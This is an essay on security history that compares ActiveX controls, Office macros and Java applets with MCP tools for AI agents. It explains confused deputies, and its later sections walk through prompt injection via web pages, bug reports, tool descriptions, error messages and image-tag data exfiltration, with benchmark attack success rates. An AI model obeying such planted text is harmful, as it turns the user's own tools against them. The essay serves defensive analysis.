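# Lessons from ActiveX, macros and applets for connecting privileged tools to language models

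## What ActiveX, macros, applets and agent tools have in common

In the 1990s, ActiveX controls, Office macros and Java applets let a web page or document run or operate software on the computer of whoever opened it. AI companies have since given language models similar reach through agents, which are programs in which a model chooses the next step. An agent can call tools that read mail, edit files or run commands, and it reads web pages and messages from strangers while it works. All four technologies can expose a *privileged interface*, meaning functions that act with the user's own powers, to *untrusted input*, meaning content that an attacker could have written. Software makers spent some two decades trying to limit the damage from the older three with safety labels, signatures, warning dialogs, sandboxes and finally removal. Most of those measures now have counterparts for agent tools.

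### Four routes to the user's powers

Microsoft announced ActiveX on 12 March 1996 as a way to liven up static web pages. An ActiveX control is a component, such as a video player or a credit-card form, that a page or document can load and operate. Controls are built on the Component Object Model (COM), the standard that Windows programs use to call one another's components, and Microsoft (1996) promoted page scripts as the "glue" between components. Any web site could offer a control for download, subject to the user's approval, or operate one already on the machine. Microsoft's *Designing Secure ActiveX Controls* warned developers that a page could operate an installed control if it had the control's class identifier, the number that identifies it in Windows. A second Microsoft release from launch day (1996) told developers they were "free to use all the functionality and richness of Windows".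 Four years later the CERT Coordination Center, a security response group at Carnegie Mellon University, invited twenty experts to study the consequences. *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (CERT Coordination Center, 2000) describes controls as binary code that can take any action the user can take, with no *sandbox*, an environment that enforces limits on what code can reach.

An Office macro is a program stored in a Word, Excel or similar document. Companies used macros to automate dull work, such as building a monthly report from a table of figures, and many still do. Anyone who could get a document to a user could supply a macro, and e-mail made that easy. A macro can control the application that opened it, and through COM and Windows functions it can also write files, start other programs and send mail from the user's account.

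A Java applet is a program that a browser downloads with a web page and runs through a plug-in. Sun Microsystems launched Java in 1995, promising that one program would run on any operating system, and applets brought games, charts and banking forms to pages that otherwise held only text and pictures. The author of any site could supply one. Sun at first limited what applets could do by running them in a sandbox, which kept them away from the user's files. In 1997 Sun began allowing a digitally signed applet to leave the sandbox if the user trusted the signer.

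The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call external tools. The AI application that the user runs is the *MCP host*, and the program that offers it tools is the *MCP server*. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024, along with servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, the Postgres database and other systems. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that every new data source had previously needed its own connector. In July 2026 the project's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The maker of a server writes the tool descriptions that the model reads, but the model also reads content from anyone whose Slack message, GitHub issue or web page passes through a tool. What that content can reach depends on the server's access. The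 US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a GitHub server with blanket access to the user's account, which let its tools read private repositories and publish what they found in public ones.

Outside text can change what an agent does through *prompt injection*, in which a model follows text it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, a web page might contain a line telling any AI assistant to forward the reader's latest e-mails. A browser only displays the line, but an agent with a mail tool may send the e-mails. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, traces the weakness to implementations that keep context, metadata and executable instructions together without strong isolation.

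### Why code for a friendly caller checks so little

A *caller* is whatever decides which function runs and with which arguments. Very often the caller is other code in the same program, an *in-process caller*, which programmers assume they can trust. Raymond Chen, a Microsoft developer, has made a good argument for this assumption many times in response to mistaken security reports.

A typical vulnerability report concerned a function, XYZ, that crashed if the caller passed it a null pointer, an address that points to nothing. Chen replied in a post for Microsoft that checking for null would achieve little, since a caller could pass another invalid address instead. An attacker able to call XYZ was also already running code in that process and could crash it without XYZ. In a post for Microsoft (2010), he applied the same reasoning to a report about running hostile code: "You're already running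 code. It's not surprising that you can run code." If an application did pass XYZ data from a stranger, Chen argued, the fault would lie in the application for letting the data cross a trust boundary unchecked. He likened the complaint to reporting a vulnerability in DeleteFile, the Windows function that deletes files.

Calls from another process get somewhat more scrutiny. Unangst (2019), in *What should you do if somebody passes a null pointer*, quotes a later post in which Chen says that an in-process caller that passes a bad pointer crashes only its own process. When the caller is in another process, the layer that carries the call stops invalid null pointers. That layer checks the form of an argument, but it cannot check whether the caller should be deleting the file it has named. The input schema of an MCP tool, which lists the parameters and their types, has the same limit.

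Chen's argument holds as long as everyone who can make the call already has the power that the call would give them. This was not true of ActiveX. The browser's restrictions kept a script on a web page from touching the user's files, but the script could call a control on the same page that had access to them. The experts at the CERT Coordination Center workshop listed ActiveX as a means for scripts to escape Internet Explorer's sandbox. A control could be free of mistakes by the standards of desktop programming and still let strangers overwrite files.

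### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority for a person who lacks it. The term dates from Norman Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept a file in SYSX with statistics on which language features people used, so the system's operators gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing records were in SYSX as well. One user learned the name of the billing file and named it as the file for debugging output. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the debugging output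 replace the billing records.

Hardy rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could not refuse file names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. Checking for the billing file's name would protect that file but leave the others in its directory exposed. The rules for opening a file had meanwhile grown so complicated that writing them down took fourteen logical operators. Hardy concluded that the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence for its home directory, and had no way to state which it was using for a given file. He proposed using a *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user who had none for the billing records could not direct output to them.

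Hardy remarked that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler its licence. With ActiveX the order was reversed. The component had the user's authority from the start, and strangers later became able to make requests of it. This allowed *repurposing*, in which an attacker uses a legitimate component for something its author did not intend. The CERT workshop ranked repurposing as a far greater worry than controls that were malicious by design. An agent is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, because it holds the user's credentials and receives the user's instructions in the same stream as text from other people.

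In Model Context Protocol's *security best practices*, "confused deputy" refers more narrowly to a proxy server that presents a single identity to an outside service on behalf of many clients. A cookie from the user's earlier approval can then let an attacker's client through without a new consent screen. This is a real case of Hardy's problem, but prompt injection produces confused deputies without such a proxy.

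### Safe for untrusted data, safe for untrusted callers

Eric Lippert, a developer of Microsoft's script engines, drew a useful distinction between two senses in which a COM component could report to Internet Explorer that it was safe. Developers often confused the two, he wrote in *Script And IE Security Part Two*, a Microsoft blog post from early 2004.

*Safe for untrusted callers* is the claim that no sequence of calls can cause harm, whoever makes them. Windows programmers also called this "safe for scripting". Lippert's example was a dictionary object, which only stores pairs of keys and values. A hostile script can call it in any order with any arguments, and the worst result is a dictionary full of useless entries. *Safe for untrusted data* is the weaker claim that no argument can cause harm if the caller is trusted. His example was the script engine. Internet Explorer could give it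 a hostile program because the engine would run that program under restrictions. But anyone able to call the engine directly could switch those restrictions off, so it was not safe for untrusted callers.

A more everyday example is a text-box control whose SaveFile method writes the box's contents to disk. Hostile text does no harm as long as the program that owns the box picks the filename, but if a script on a web page picks it, the script can overwrite part of the operating system.

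Neither claim is the same as trust in the component's author. Lippert calls a control trusted when the user believes its author is honest and competent, but such a control may still be dangerous to expose. Microsoft's *Deploying ActiveX Controls on the Web with the Internet Component Download* also warned developers that a malicious script might use a reputable company's component to delete files or install macro viruses.

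Agents blur the distinction between tools that are safe with untrusted data and tools that are safe with untrusted callers. When Internet Explorer passed a web page's code to the script engine, the browser controlled its own calls to the engine, and the code could not change them. A language model has no such separation, because the page it reads as data can also influence which tool it calls next and with what arguments. A mail tool that safely handles any text in the message body can still do harm if a prompt injection chooses the recipient. If an agent reads strangers' content, its tools would have to be safe no matter who controls the call. Few useful tools can meet that standard, and a tool that sends a given message to a given address cannot.

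An attacker who plants instructions can influence an agent's tool calls but doesn't fully control them. A script does what its author wrote every time, whereas a model often ignores planted instructions, and how often depends on the model and the wording. A designer who wants a guarantee still has to plan for the cases where the model follows them.

### The four-condition test

Four conditions describe the pattern that ActiveX made notorious:

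1. The interface carries the user's authority.
2. Its designers expected cooperative callers.
3. Content that an attacker wrote can cause calls.
4. The main barrier is a question to the user.

An engineer can check a real product for each of these shared features. They can make a call under a test account to see what it reaches, read what the interface verifies before acting, plant a page and watch whether it triggers calls, and click "yes" to see whether anything else blocks the action.

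| | User's authority | Cooperative callers expected | Attacker's content causes calls | Question as main barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveX controls | Yes, in full | Mostly | Yes, from any web page | Yes |
| Office macros | Yes, in full | Yes | Yes, once the document's macros run | Yes, for most of their history |
| Java applets | Only outside the sandbox | Only outside the sandbox | Yes, from any web page | Only for leaving the sandbox |
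| MCP tools | Normally, on local servers | Largely | Yes, when a prompt injection succeeds | Usually, if the host asks at all |

The "mostly" for ActiveX reflects a mixed history. Before 1996, the controls were called OLE Controls and were components for desktop programs such as Visual Basic and Access, where the caller was the developer's own application. Microsoft did foresee hostile scripts. *Scripting Security Hazards*, a document from its 1996 development kit, defined safe for scripting as a promise that no script, however malicious, could harm the user through the control. But each control's author decided whether to make that promise. If the author had not made it, the browser at its medium security level asked the user whether to let scripts use the control anyway.

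Unlike the other cases, an applet fits the pattern only once a signature and the user's trust let it out of its sandbox. Sun's designers assumed from the outset that an applet's author might be hostile, so a sandboxed applet does not meet the criteria on authority, friendly callers or asking the user. Applets are therefore a useful comparison for anyone who thinks the problem was running strangers' code at all.

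A local MCP server runs outside the host. Under *stdio* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification for local connections, the host's client component launches the server as a separate process and exchanges messages with it. This separation protects the host's memory, and a crash in the server need not bring the host down. But it does little to protect the user's files, because a process started by the user's application normally has all the user's permissions. In their security guidance, the maintainers tell host developers to warn users of this and recommend a sandbox. Remote servers have no automatic access to the user's machine, but they may have access to the user's accounts on services such as GitHub.

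MCP's designers first had in mind a single AI application talking to a local server process, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees the protocol. The current specification relies less on callers being friendly. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. A server can do all of that and still carry out a well-formed request that began as a sentence on an attacker's web page. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of servers on the open internet, calls a misconfigured server an amplifier because it can turn an attacker's influence over tool descriptions or outputs into actions on real systems.

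The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that applications show confirmation prompts, but a host can conform without following these recommendations. The NSA found that many implementations ask the user to click "yes" or "allow", while others have no way to record such approvals. It also found that a server the user has approved can often gain new capabilities without further approval.

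Language models did not require this arrangement. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP with ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. A plugin ran on its provider's servers, could perform only the operations in its published manifest, and went through a mandatory review, so even a successful injection could do less. Few developers or users adopted plugins, partly because plugins could not express complicated procedures, and OpenAI closed them in April 2024. Agent Skills, a format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025, is less restrictive. A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions and optional scripts, which some hosts run with the user's full local privileges. In December 2025, security researchers used a skill to run live ransomware. After a single approval from the user, the skill could read and write files, download code and open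 network connections without further prompts.

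## How web pages and documents came to control desktop software

In the 1990s, a web page could request a piece of desktop software from Windows with a few lines of script. In Microsoft's *Code Security Part One*, Eric Lippert gives the example of a script that requests a component called Scripting.FileSystemObject and uses it to delete a file. Administrators used this component in scripts that copied, moved and deleted files, and nothing about it was malicious.

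Windows would not have stopped the deletion, because Internet Explorer and any component inside it ran with the user's permissions. Microsoft therefore built a second security system into the browser, which sorted pages by the site they came from and limited what their scripts could do. With the settings Lippert described, a page from a site on the user's trusted list might get FileSystemObject, an ordinary page might trigger a warning, and a page from a restricted site would get an error.

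### From a script to a component

Lippert traced the rest of the path in a later post for Microsoft and in Microsoft's *Script In IE Security Part Five*. Inside Internet Explorer, the request goes through seven stages:

1. The script names the component it wants, here Scripting.FileSystemObject.
2. The script engine, which runs the page's code, looks up the name in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. There it finds the component's class identifier and the location of its library, a file of program code.
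3. The engine asks the browser's security manager whether policy allows that class to run. This check can stop a component that is on a list of known dangers, or every component if the user has turned ActiveX off.
4. Windows loads the library into the browser's process, and the library's start-up code runs.
5. A part of the library called a class factory creates the object.
6. The security manager checks whether the object claims to be safe for untrusted callers. If it does not, the engine normally discards the object and the script gets an error.
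7. If the object passes, the script can call its methods, which are the functions it offers, with whatever arguments the page's author chose.

FileSystemObject is not marked as safe, so the script normally fails at the sixth stage, before it can delete anything. A page can also embed a component with an HTML OBJECT tag, which gives the class identifier directly instead of the name. Internet Explorer then looks for an installed copy and, if it finds none, tries the download address the page supplies.

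By the time the browser checks whether the object is safe, the component's code has already run. Lippert acknowledged that this was too late if the component was hostile. As he explained in his earlier post for Microsoft, the design assumed that users had chosen to trust whatever was on their machines. But people who installed Office to write letters were not agreeing to let web pages use its components, and they probably did not know it had any. A speaker at the CERT Coordination Center workshop counted 2,565 COM objects on his own Windows 2000 computer. Of these, 144 were ActiveX controls, and 46 controls carried the label that let scripts use them. A control that one person installed was available to everyone who used the machine.

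Loading a component could do harm even if the script never called it. CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft Internet Explorer can use any COM object* (2005) warned that a page could refer to any COM object on the system, including objects not designed for a browser. In *IE6 javaprxy.dll COM instantiation heap corruption*, sk0L and Eiszner (2005) reported that at least 20 objects embedded in a page on an average Windows XP system crashed immediately or failed after a few reloads. One was the JView Profiler, a Microsoft component for Java developers. Microsoft released an update that stopped Internet Explorer from loading it, explaining that the component was never meant to be used there.

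### Why the browser judged whole objects

The safety check applies to the object as a whole. FileSystemObject has one method that deletes folders and another that extracts a filename's extension, but a web page could use either both methods or neither. According to Lippert, the script security system was not sophisticated enough to distinguish an object's dangerous methods from its safe ones, so it blocked scripts from creating dangerous objects at all.

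A finer check would have needed reliable information about what each method did. The engine could look up in the registry where a component's code was and whether its maker called it safe, but the registry did not describe the effects of DeleteFolder. The component's maker would have had to supply a description of every method. Even then, the browser could not have enforced those descriptions against the component's own code, which ran with the browser's full powers once Windows had loaded the library. Lippert called this all-or-nothing trust an important shortcoming. Microsoft's later .NET system could run installed code while withholding some permissions from it.

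Blocking a whole object was restrictive but fairly safe. If the object was approved, a page could use everything it offered, so a single dangerous method was enough to undo the protection.

### The Office 2000 UA control

The help system in Microsoft Office 2000 could carry out steps of a task as well as describe them. An Excel user who looked up how to copy only the formulas from cells would see a list of instructions, one with a "Show Me" link. Clicking the link opened the Paste Special dialog, according to Microsoft's *Update available for Office 2000 UA Control vulnerability*. A component called the Office 2000 UA Control did this. Office's help pages contained scripts much like those on web pages, which is probably why Microsoft had marked the control safe for scripting.

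Microsoft gave the Office 2000 UA control far more power than it needed to open a few dialogs. In *Microsoft Office 2000 UA Control Scripting*, an advisory for the security company @Stake, DilDog (2000) reported that the control could perform almost any action in Office that a user could perform from the keyboard. Office installed the control by default, without public documentation, and any web page could call it.

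DilDog published a harmless demonstration web page with the advisory. The page first loaded an ordinary Word document in a frame, which started Word. It then created the UA control, attached it to the running copy of Word and brought Word to the front. It used the control to open the macro security dialog, select "Low" and click "OK". Finally, it loaded a second Word document, this one containing a macro, which Word ran without asking.

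In Microsoft's *Script In IE Security Part Three*, Lippert explained that Internet Explorer's script engines refused any direct request from a web page to connect to a running program, partly because such a connection might give a hostile script access to Office's powerful functions. But the UA control was a new object, created in the permitted way, and it connected to Word on the page's behalf.

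The attack got past several protections. CERT Coordination Center's *Office 2000 UA Control incorrectly marked safe for scripting* (2000) confirmed that the control had a valid signature. The signature correctly identified Microsoft as the maker, but the safety label was wrong. Word's macro warning would normally have let the user refuse the second document's macro, but the UA control could operate the dialog that contained the warning's setting. Word accepted the choice of "Low" as though the user had made it.

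An attacker could also put the script in an e-mail. The CERT Coordination Center said that with the default settings of Internet Explorer 5 and Outlook 2000, the attack would work without the victim opening an attachment or confirming a warning. Moving e-mail into Internet Explorer's restricted zone was not enough to prevent the attack, because that zone still allowed scripts to run.

Microsoft released a patch on 12 May 2000, the same day as DilDog's advisory. *Patch Available for "Office 2000 UA Control" Vulnerability* (2000) said that the patch removed all the unsafe functions and that "Show Me" would no longer work. The pop-up definitions in Office's help pages stopped working too. Microsoft conceded in answers to customers' questions, reposted to a mailing list as *Microsoft oops!* (2000), that the control had offered "fairly powerful functionality that is inappropriate for use by web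 sites".

A help page that used "Show Me" to open the Paste Special dialog relied on the same ability as a hostile page that opened the macro security dialog. Microsoft could have tried to restrict the control to genuine help pages or to a short list of harmless dialogs, but it gave up the feature instead. The replacement control was also marked safe for scripting, but it exposed much less.

### From a document to the mail program

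Office macros gave attackers the same powers more directly. The attacker's code was inside the document, so it did not need a web page to call a component from outside. Once running, the macro made its calls from within the Word or Excel process.

Concept, which appeared in 1995, was the first macro virus to spread widely. Word automatically ran any macro named AutoOpen when the user opened the document that contained it. Concept used this to copy its macros into Word's default template, which supplies settings and macros to other documents. One of these macros took over the "Save As" command. The technical analysis *Concept* describes how each document the user then saved with that command received a copy of the virus. Opening one of those documents on another computer started the process again.

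Apart from copying itself, the Concept virus did almost nothing. It displayed a box containing the number 1, and its "PayLoad" macro, which never ran, contained only the comment "That's enough to prove my point." Word's designers had intended macros to run when a document opened, to change commands and to copy themselves between files, so Concept did not rely on a programming error.

Viruses had previously spread by attaching themselves to programs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95*. The Concept virus could spread through documents such as letters and reports. Because it ran inside Word, it could infect Macintosh computers as well as three versions of Windows. It also undermined a hope that viruses would die out along with DOS, Microsoft's older operating system. Virus Bulletin's *In the Beginning was the Word* (2016), a reprint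 of a November 1996 article, counted about ten thousand viruses for DOS and fewer than twenty for Windows.

In August 1995 Microsoft accidentally included the Concept virus on a compatibility-testing CD-ROM that it sent to hundreds of computer manufacturers, according to *MS-Word Macro Viruses*. The US Department of Energy's security response team, CIAC, warned in *CRITICAL Information Concerning Word Macro Viruses* that documents moved between computers much more than programs did, and that macro viruses were easy to write or modify. In September 1995 the team knew of two macro viruses, both harmless. By February 1996 it had reported five more, two of which could do damage.

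Concept stayed within Word and depended on people to pass documents on. Melissa, which began spreading on 26 March 1999, made the mail program do that work. Its author, David L. Smith, posted an infected Word document to an internet newsgroup with a promise of passwords for pornographic sites. When someone opened the document and allowed its macros to run, Melissa went through the following steps, according to an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center (1999):

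1. It lowered Word's macro security setting, so that later macros would run without a warning.
2. It checked the registry for a mark showing that it had already sent its messages from that computer.
3. If it found no mark, it opened Microsoft Outlook's address books and sent an infected document to the first 50 entries in each, then left the mark.
4. It infected Word's default template, which passed the virus to new documents.

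The macro requested Outlook from Windows by its component name, much as Lippert's script requested FileSystemObject. Internet Explorer would have checked whether the object was safe for untrusted callers. Word made no such check, because once the user had allowed a macro to run, Word treated it as trusted code. Outlook then sent the messages as it would have for any office program that mailed out reports.

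Recipients saw a message from someone they knew, with the subject line "Important Message From" followed by the sender's name. The text described the attachment as the document they had asked for. If an entry in the address book was a mailing list, everyone on the list received a copy. Melissa also infected the victim's own documents and could attach one of those instead, so it sometimes sent confidential files to other people.

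The CERT Coordination Center found that Melissa involved no new vulnerability. Its separate FAQ on the virus (CERT Coordination Center, 1999) stressed that receiving the e-mail was harmless unless the victim opened the attachment and permitted macros. Melissa therefore depended on a mistake by the user, while the later attack through the UA control did not. DilDog warned that a worm could combine the two methods by using an e-mail to turn off macro protection and then mailing itself to everyone in the address book.

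The best official figures for the damage come from Smith's prosecution. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of "Melissa" Computer Virus Pleads Guilty to State and Federal Charges* (1999) reported more than one million infected personal computers in North America. In his plea agreement, Smith acknowledged more than $80 million in damage. The department thanked ICSA.net for a survey that included a loss analysis, so the $80 million figure is probably an estimate rather than a sum of audited claims. Melissa did not delete files. Much of the cost came from overloaded mail servers, networks that organisations had to shut down, and cleaning infected machines.

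### The Quicken demonstration

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' group, had shown on German television in January 1997 how an attacker could use this kind of access to steal money. Its ActiveX control looked for Quicken, a popular program for managing personal finances and paying bills through a bank, and if it found the program, it added a transfer to the list of payments waiting to go out.

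German banks protected online payments with a fixed PIN and single-use transaction numbers, or TANs. Debora Weber-Wulff (1997) explained in *Electronic Funds Transfer without stealing PIN/TAN* that the control did not have to steal either, because Quicken kept the false order with the user's genuine ones. The next time the user paid their bills, they entered a valid PIN and TAN for the whole batch, and the bank carried out the attacker's transfer along with the rest.

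The bank had received genuine codes from its customer, and Quicken had sent a payment from its own list. But Quicken could not distinguish an order the user had typed from one that another program on the same computer had added, which made it a confused deputy. A more secure code would have made no difference, because the user was entering it willingly.

Weber-Wulff, who taught at a technical university in Berlin, discussed remedies with her students. Requiring a separate TAN for every transfer would have made the extra payment more noticeable, but banks issued only 50 TANs at a time, and small companies often paid many bills together. The only solution the class found was to stop browsers from running any ActiveX component without express permission, which would defeat part of the purpose of ActiveX. If the customer noticed the payment in time, the bank could at least trace the account that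 received it.

Accounts of the demonstration differ on how much the victim had to do. Weber-Wulff, relying on a newspaper report, wrote that the control started automatically when someone visited the site. Wingfield (1997), in *ActiveX used as hacking tool*, reported that the control was unsigned and that Internet Explorer users first had to accept it. A Microsoft manager told him that the lesson was not to take "candy from strangers", meaning that people should not run anonymous code. This advice was reasonable for the club's control, which was hostile from the start, but less helpful for software from reputable companies, such as the UA control that Microsoft later shipped with Office.

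### Why repurposing became the main concern

The experts at the CERT Coordination Center workshop had two reasons for ranking repurposing above deliberately hostile controls such as Exploder, which a programmer had written to show what a web page could do. Very few openly malicious controls existed, and Microsoft's signature system already protected against them about as well as anyone could reasonably expect. Neither point applied to a legitimate control with a flaw. Attackers did not have to persuade users to trust it, because users already trusted the company that made it and often had it installed.

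The other reason was that ActiveX in effect required programmers to build a separate sandbox for each control that accepted calls from scripts. The control had to behave well given "any input, in any order". The experts pointed out that scripts could combine a control's functions in ways its programmer had never anticipated. They also noted that even Java's single sandbox had proved hard to get right. With ActiveX, one careless programmer could expose everybody who had that programmer's control.

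One speaker brought to the workshop a survey of known flaws that supports this judgement. Its main list has 35 entries, some about the same control. All concern products from software companies, and 26 are listed as Microsoft's. One control let a page create or change files on the user's disk, and the Kak virus exploited it widely. Another, from Adobe, had a programming error that let a page run any command. A Microsoft text box let pages read whatever the user had last copied to the clipboard. The speaker cautioned that the list might be incomplete or partly inaccurate, and it covers reported flaws, not how often attackers used them. It is good evidence that legitimate controls could be dangerous, but it doesn't show how much harm they did compared with hostile ones.

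Removing a flawed control from one's own computer did not always end the danger. The control's signature remained valid after someone discovered the flaw, so an attacker could keep a copy and offer it to people who had never installed it. They would see a genuine signature from a company they trusted. The survey also described a Microsoft installation control that accepted any package with Microsoft's signature, so a web page might be able to install such packages without asking the user.

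Some flaws had no good fix because the control's useful function was also the dangerous one. The experts cited XEnroll, a Microsoft control that web sites used to issue digital certificates to visitors. It had to write files to work, and a hostile page could use it to create files with any name. The patch appeared only to limit how many times a page could call the control.

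## How a language model comes to call tools on an attacker's behalf

To use the Office 2000 UA control, an attacker had to write a script that created it and called its functions by name, but ordinary sentences can be enough to use an agent's tools. The model already has a list of the tools and the format for calling them, so it can turn a sentence on a web page into a working request.

### A tool call from start to finish

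Suppose a developer asks an agent to deal with the new bug reports in a software project. Model Context Protocol's current specification, dated 28 July 2026, sets out the messages that pass between the host and the server. It leaves open how the model decides what to do. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The client, the part of the host that talks to a server, sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of its parameters. The server's maker wrote all of this, so a dishonest maker can plant instructions here.
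2. The host puts the descriptions into the model's context, which is the text the model works from, along with the developer's request. If the host has connected several servers, the model sees all their descriptions together.
3. The model picks a tool that fetches bug reports, and the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments.
4. The server returns the reports, and the client passes them to the model. Anyone who can file a bug report can now put text in front of the model.
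5. The model proposes its next call, such as an edit to a file. No new text enters at this point, but a bug report can now influence which tool the model picks and what arguments it writes.
6. The host may ask the developer to approve the call. The specification recommends showing the arguments, so that the developer has a chance to notice private data on its way out.
7. The server carries out the call with whatever access it has. It may first ask the user for a missing detail or a confirmation, in wording that the server supplies.
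8. The result goes into the context, and the model either answers the developer or proposes another call. Each new result can bring in more text from strangers.

The server has little information for deciding whether to carry out a call. The request must include the tool's name and arguments, the protocol version, and the client's name and capabilities. None of these fields shows whether an e-mail address in the arguments came from the user or from a bug report.

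Checks on the results are also limited. A server can publish a schema for its output. In the specification's example, a weather tool returns a temperature, a humidity reading and a description of conditions. The schema would reject a sentence in the temperature field, but the description can contain any text. The specification also requires servers to sanitise their output. This works well against hostile web code, because a program can recognise and remove its tags, but a request to forward an e-mail looks the same whether a colleague or an attacker wrote it.

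Error messages are an easily overlooked means of attack. The specification recommends passing a tool's errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. One example is a message that a departure date must be in the future. A hostile server can put its own instructions in an error message, where the model would normally find advice about what to do next.

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol also removed sessions, which servers had used to keep track of work in progress, so that any copy of a server could answer any request. A server that needs to remember a shopping basket now gives the model an identifier for it, and the model includes that identifier in later calls. The specification warns that on servers where users log in, such an identifier is "a name, not a capability", so the server must check on every call that the user may use the basket. Norman Hardy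 drew this distinction in 1988. The check stops one user from reaching another's basket, but it doesn't help when an attacker's text persuades the agent to misuse its own user's basket.

### Why data can become the caller

Unlike Internet Explorer's script engine, an agent that reads strangers' content and holds useful tools cannot promise to be safe for untrusted data. The argument for this has four premises:

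1. The agent reads content that an attacker may have written.
2. The model receives that content in the same stream as its instructions, and nothing outside the model keeps the two apart.
3. What the model has read can determine which tool it calls next and with what arguments.
4. Some sequence of the calls available to the agent would harm the user.

If all four are true, an attacker may be able to write text that leads to a harmful call, in which case the text is effectively the caller as far as the server is concerned.

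The first premise is true of most useful agents. In describing the risks to its browser extension, Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script as a possible source of malicious instructions. The argument would not apply to an agent that only reads files its owner wrote, as long as none of those files quotes an outsider.

The second premise describes how current models work. Remote MCP's *The "S" in Tool Calling stands for Security* explains that system prompts, user input, tool descriptions and tool results all reach the model in a single stream of tokens, the units of text it processes. Database programmers faced a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. They solved it with prepared statements, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. Developers mark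 which parts of a model's context come from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to treat the parts differently, but no mechanism outside the model's training enforces the distinction.

The third premise has exceptions. A developer can have the agent commit to a sequence of tool calls before it reads anything from outside, or have a separate program refuse calls whose arguments came from a stranger. Such designs give up some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive. An ordinary agent is supposed to choose its next step based on what it has just read. A developer who asks it to fix a bug wants the bug report to affect which file it edits.

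Limiting an agent to tools that only read does not necessarily avoid the fourth premise, because reading can also leak data. In April 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to steal a user's conversation history with an image tag. The attacker's text induced the model to display an image whose web address contained the history, and the user's software sent the history to the attacker's server when it tried to load the image. The programmer Simon Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world, none of which requires a tool that deletes or changes anything.

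The most important objection is that developers can train models to ignore instructions in the content they read. If this training always worked, the second premise would no longer matter, because the model would keep data and instructions apart.

### How often injections succeed

Training and other safeguards have made injections much less likely to succeed against the best models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its safety report on the model, gives results from a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose from public competitions because they worked against many models. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company in the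 comparison, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the rest.

*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, tested newer models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It allowed five attempts, and the results vary widely between models. A third test, Gray Swan's Shade, uses an attacking program that learns from its failures. Anthropic reports Shade results for 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

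| Test | Model | Attempts | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 4.8% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | 9.2% |
| FrontierBreach | Gemini 4 Carbon | 5 | 2.4% |
| FrontierBreach | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 7.6% |
| FrontierBreach | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 10.0% |
| FrontierBreach | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 | 50.0% |
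| FrontierBreach | Grok 4.5 | 5 | 91.4% |
| Shade, coding | Claude Fable 5.1, no injection filter | 200 | 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Shade, coding | Claude Fable 5.1, with injection filter | 200 | 18 of 40 scenarios |

The companies behind these figures have a stake in the results. Anthropic is reporting on its own models, though Gray Swan ran the benchmark. PromptArmor sells protection against the attacks it measures. FrontierBreach's margins of error are wide enough that the order of its leading models is uncertain.

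The gap between 1.0% and 31 scenarios out of 40 comes largely from the kind of attacker. Gray Swan's benchmark replays known attacks, while Shade trains its attacker on the test scenarios using earlier Claude models, then runs it against the new one. About 9% of Shade's individual attempts against the unfiltered Fable 5.1 succeeded. Anthropic calls the Shade test deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know the details of the system they are attacking and risk discovery with each attempt. But it warns that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security".

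Anthropic's reports show how quickly a fixed test can become outdated. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported that the model's failure rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts. In the later card for Fable 5.1, whose results included Gray Swan's newer attacks and scenarios, the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%.

The best result so far is for browser agents. The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, and Anthropic's card for Opus 5 lists browser use among the areas where resistance to injection improved most. Safeguards outside the model account for much of this success. VentureBeat found in the card for the earlier Opus 4.8 that attempts against its browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic later explained that it had generated its browser attacks by testing Opus 4.7. These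 attacks still worked against newer models without the additional safeguards.

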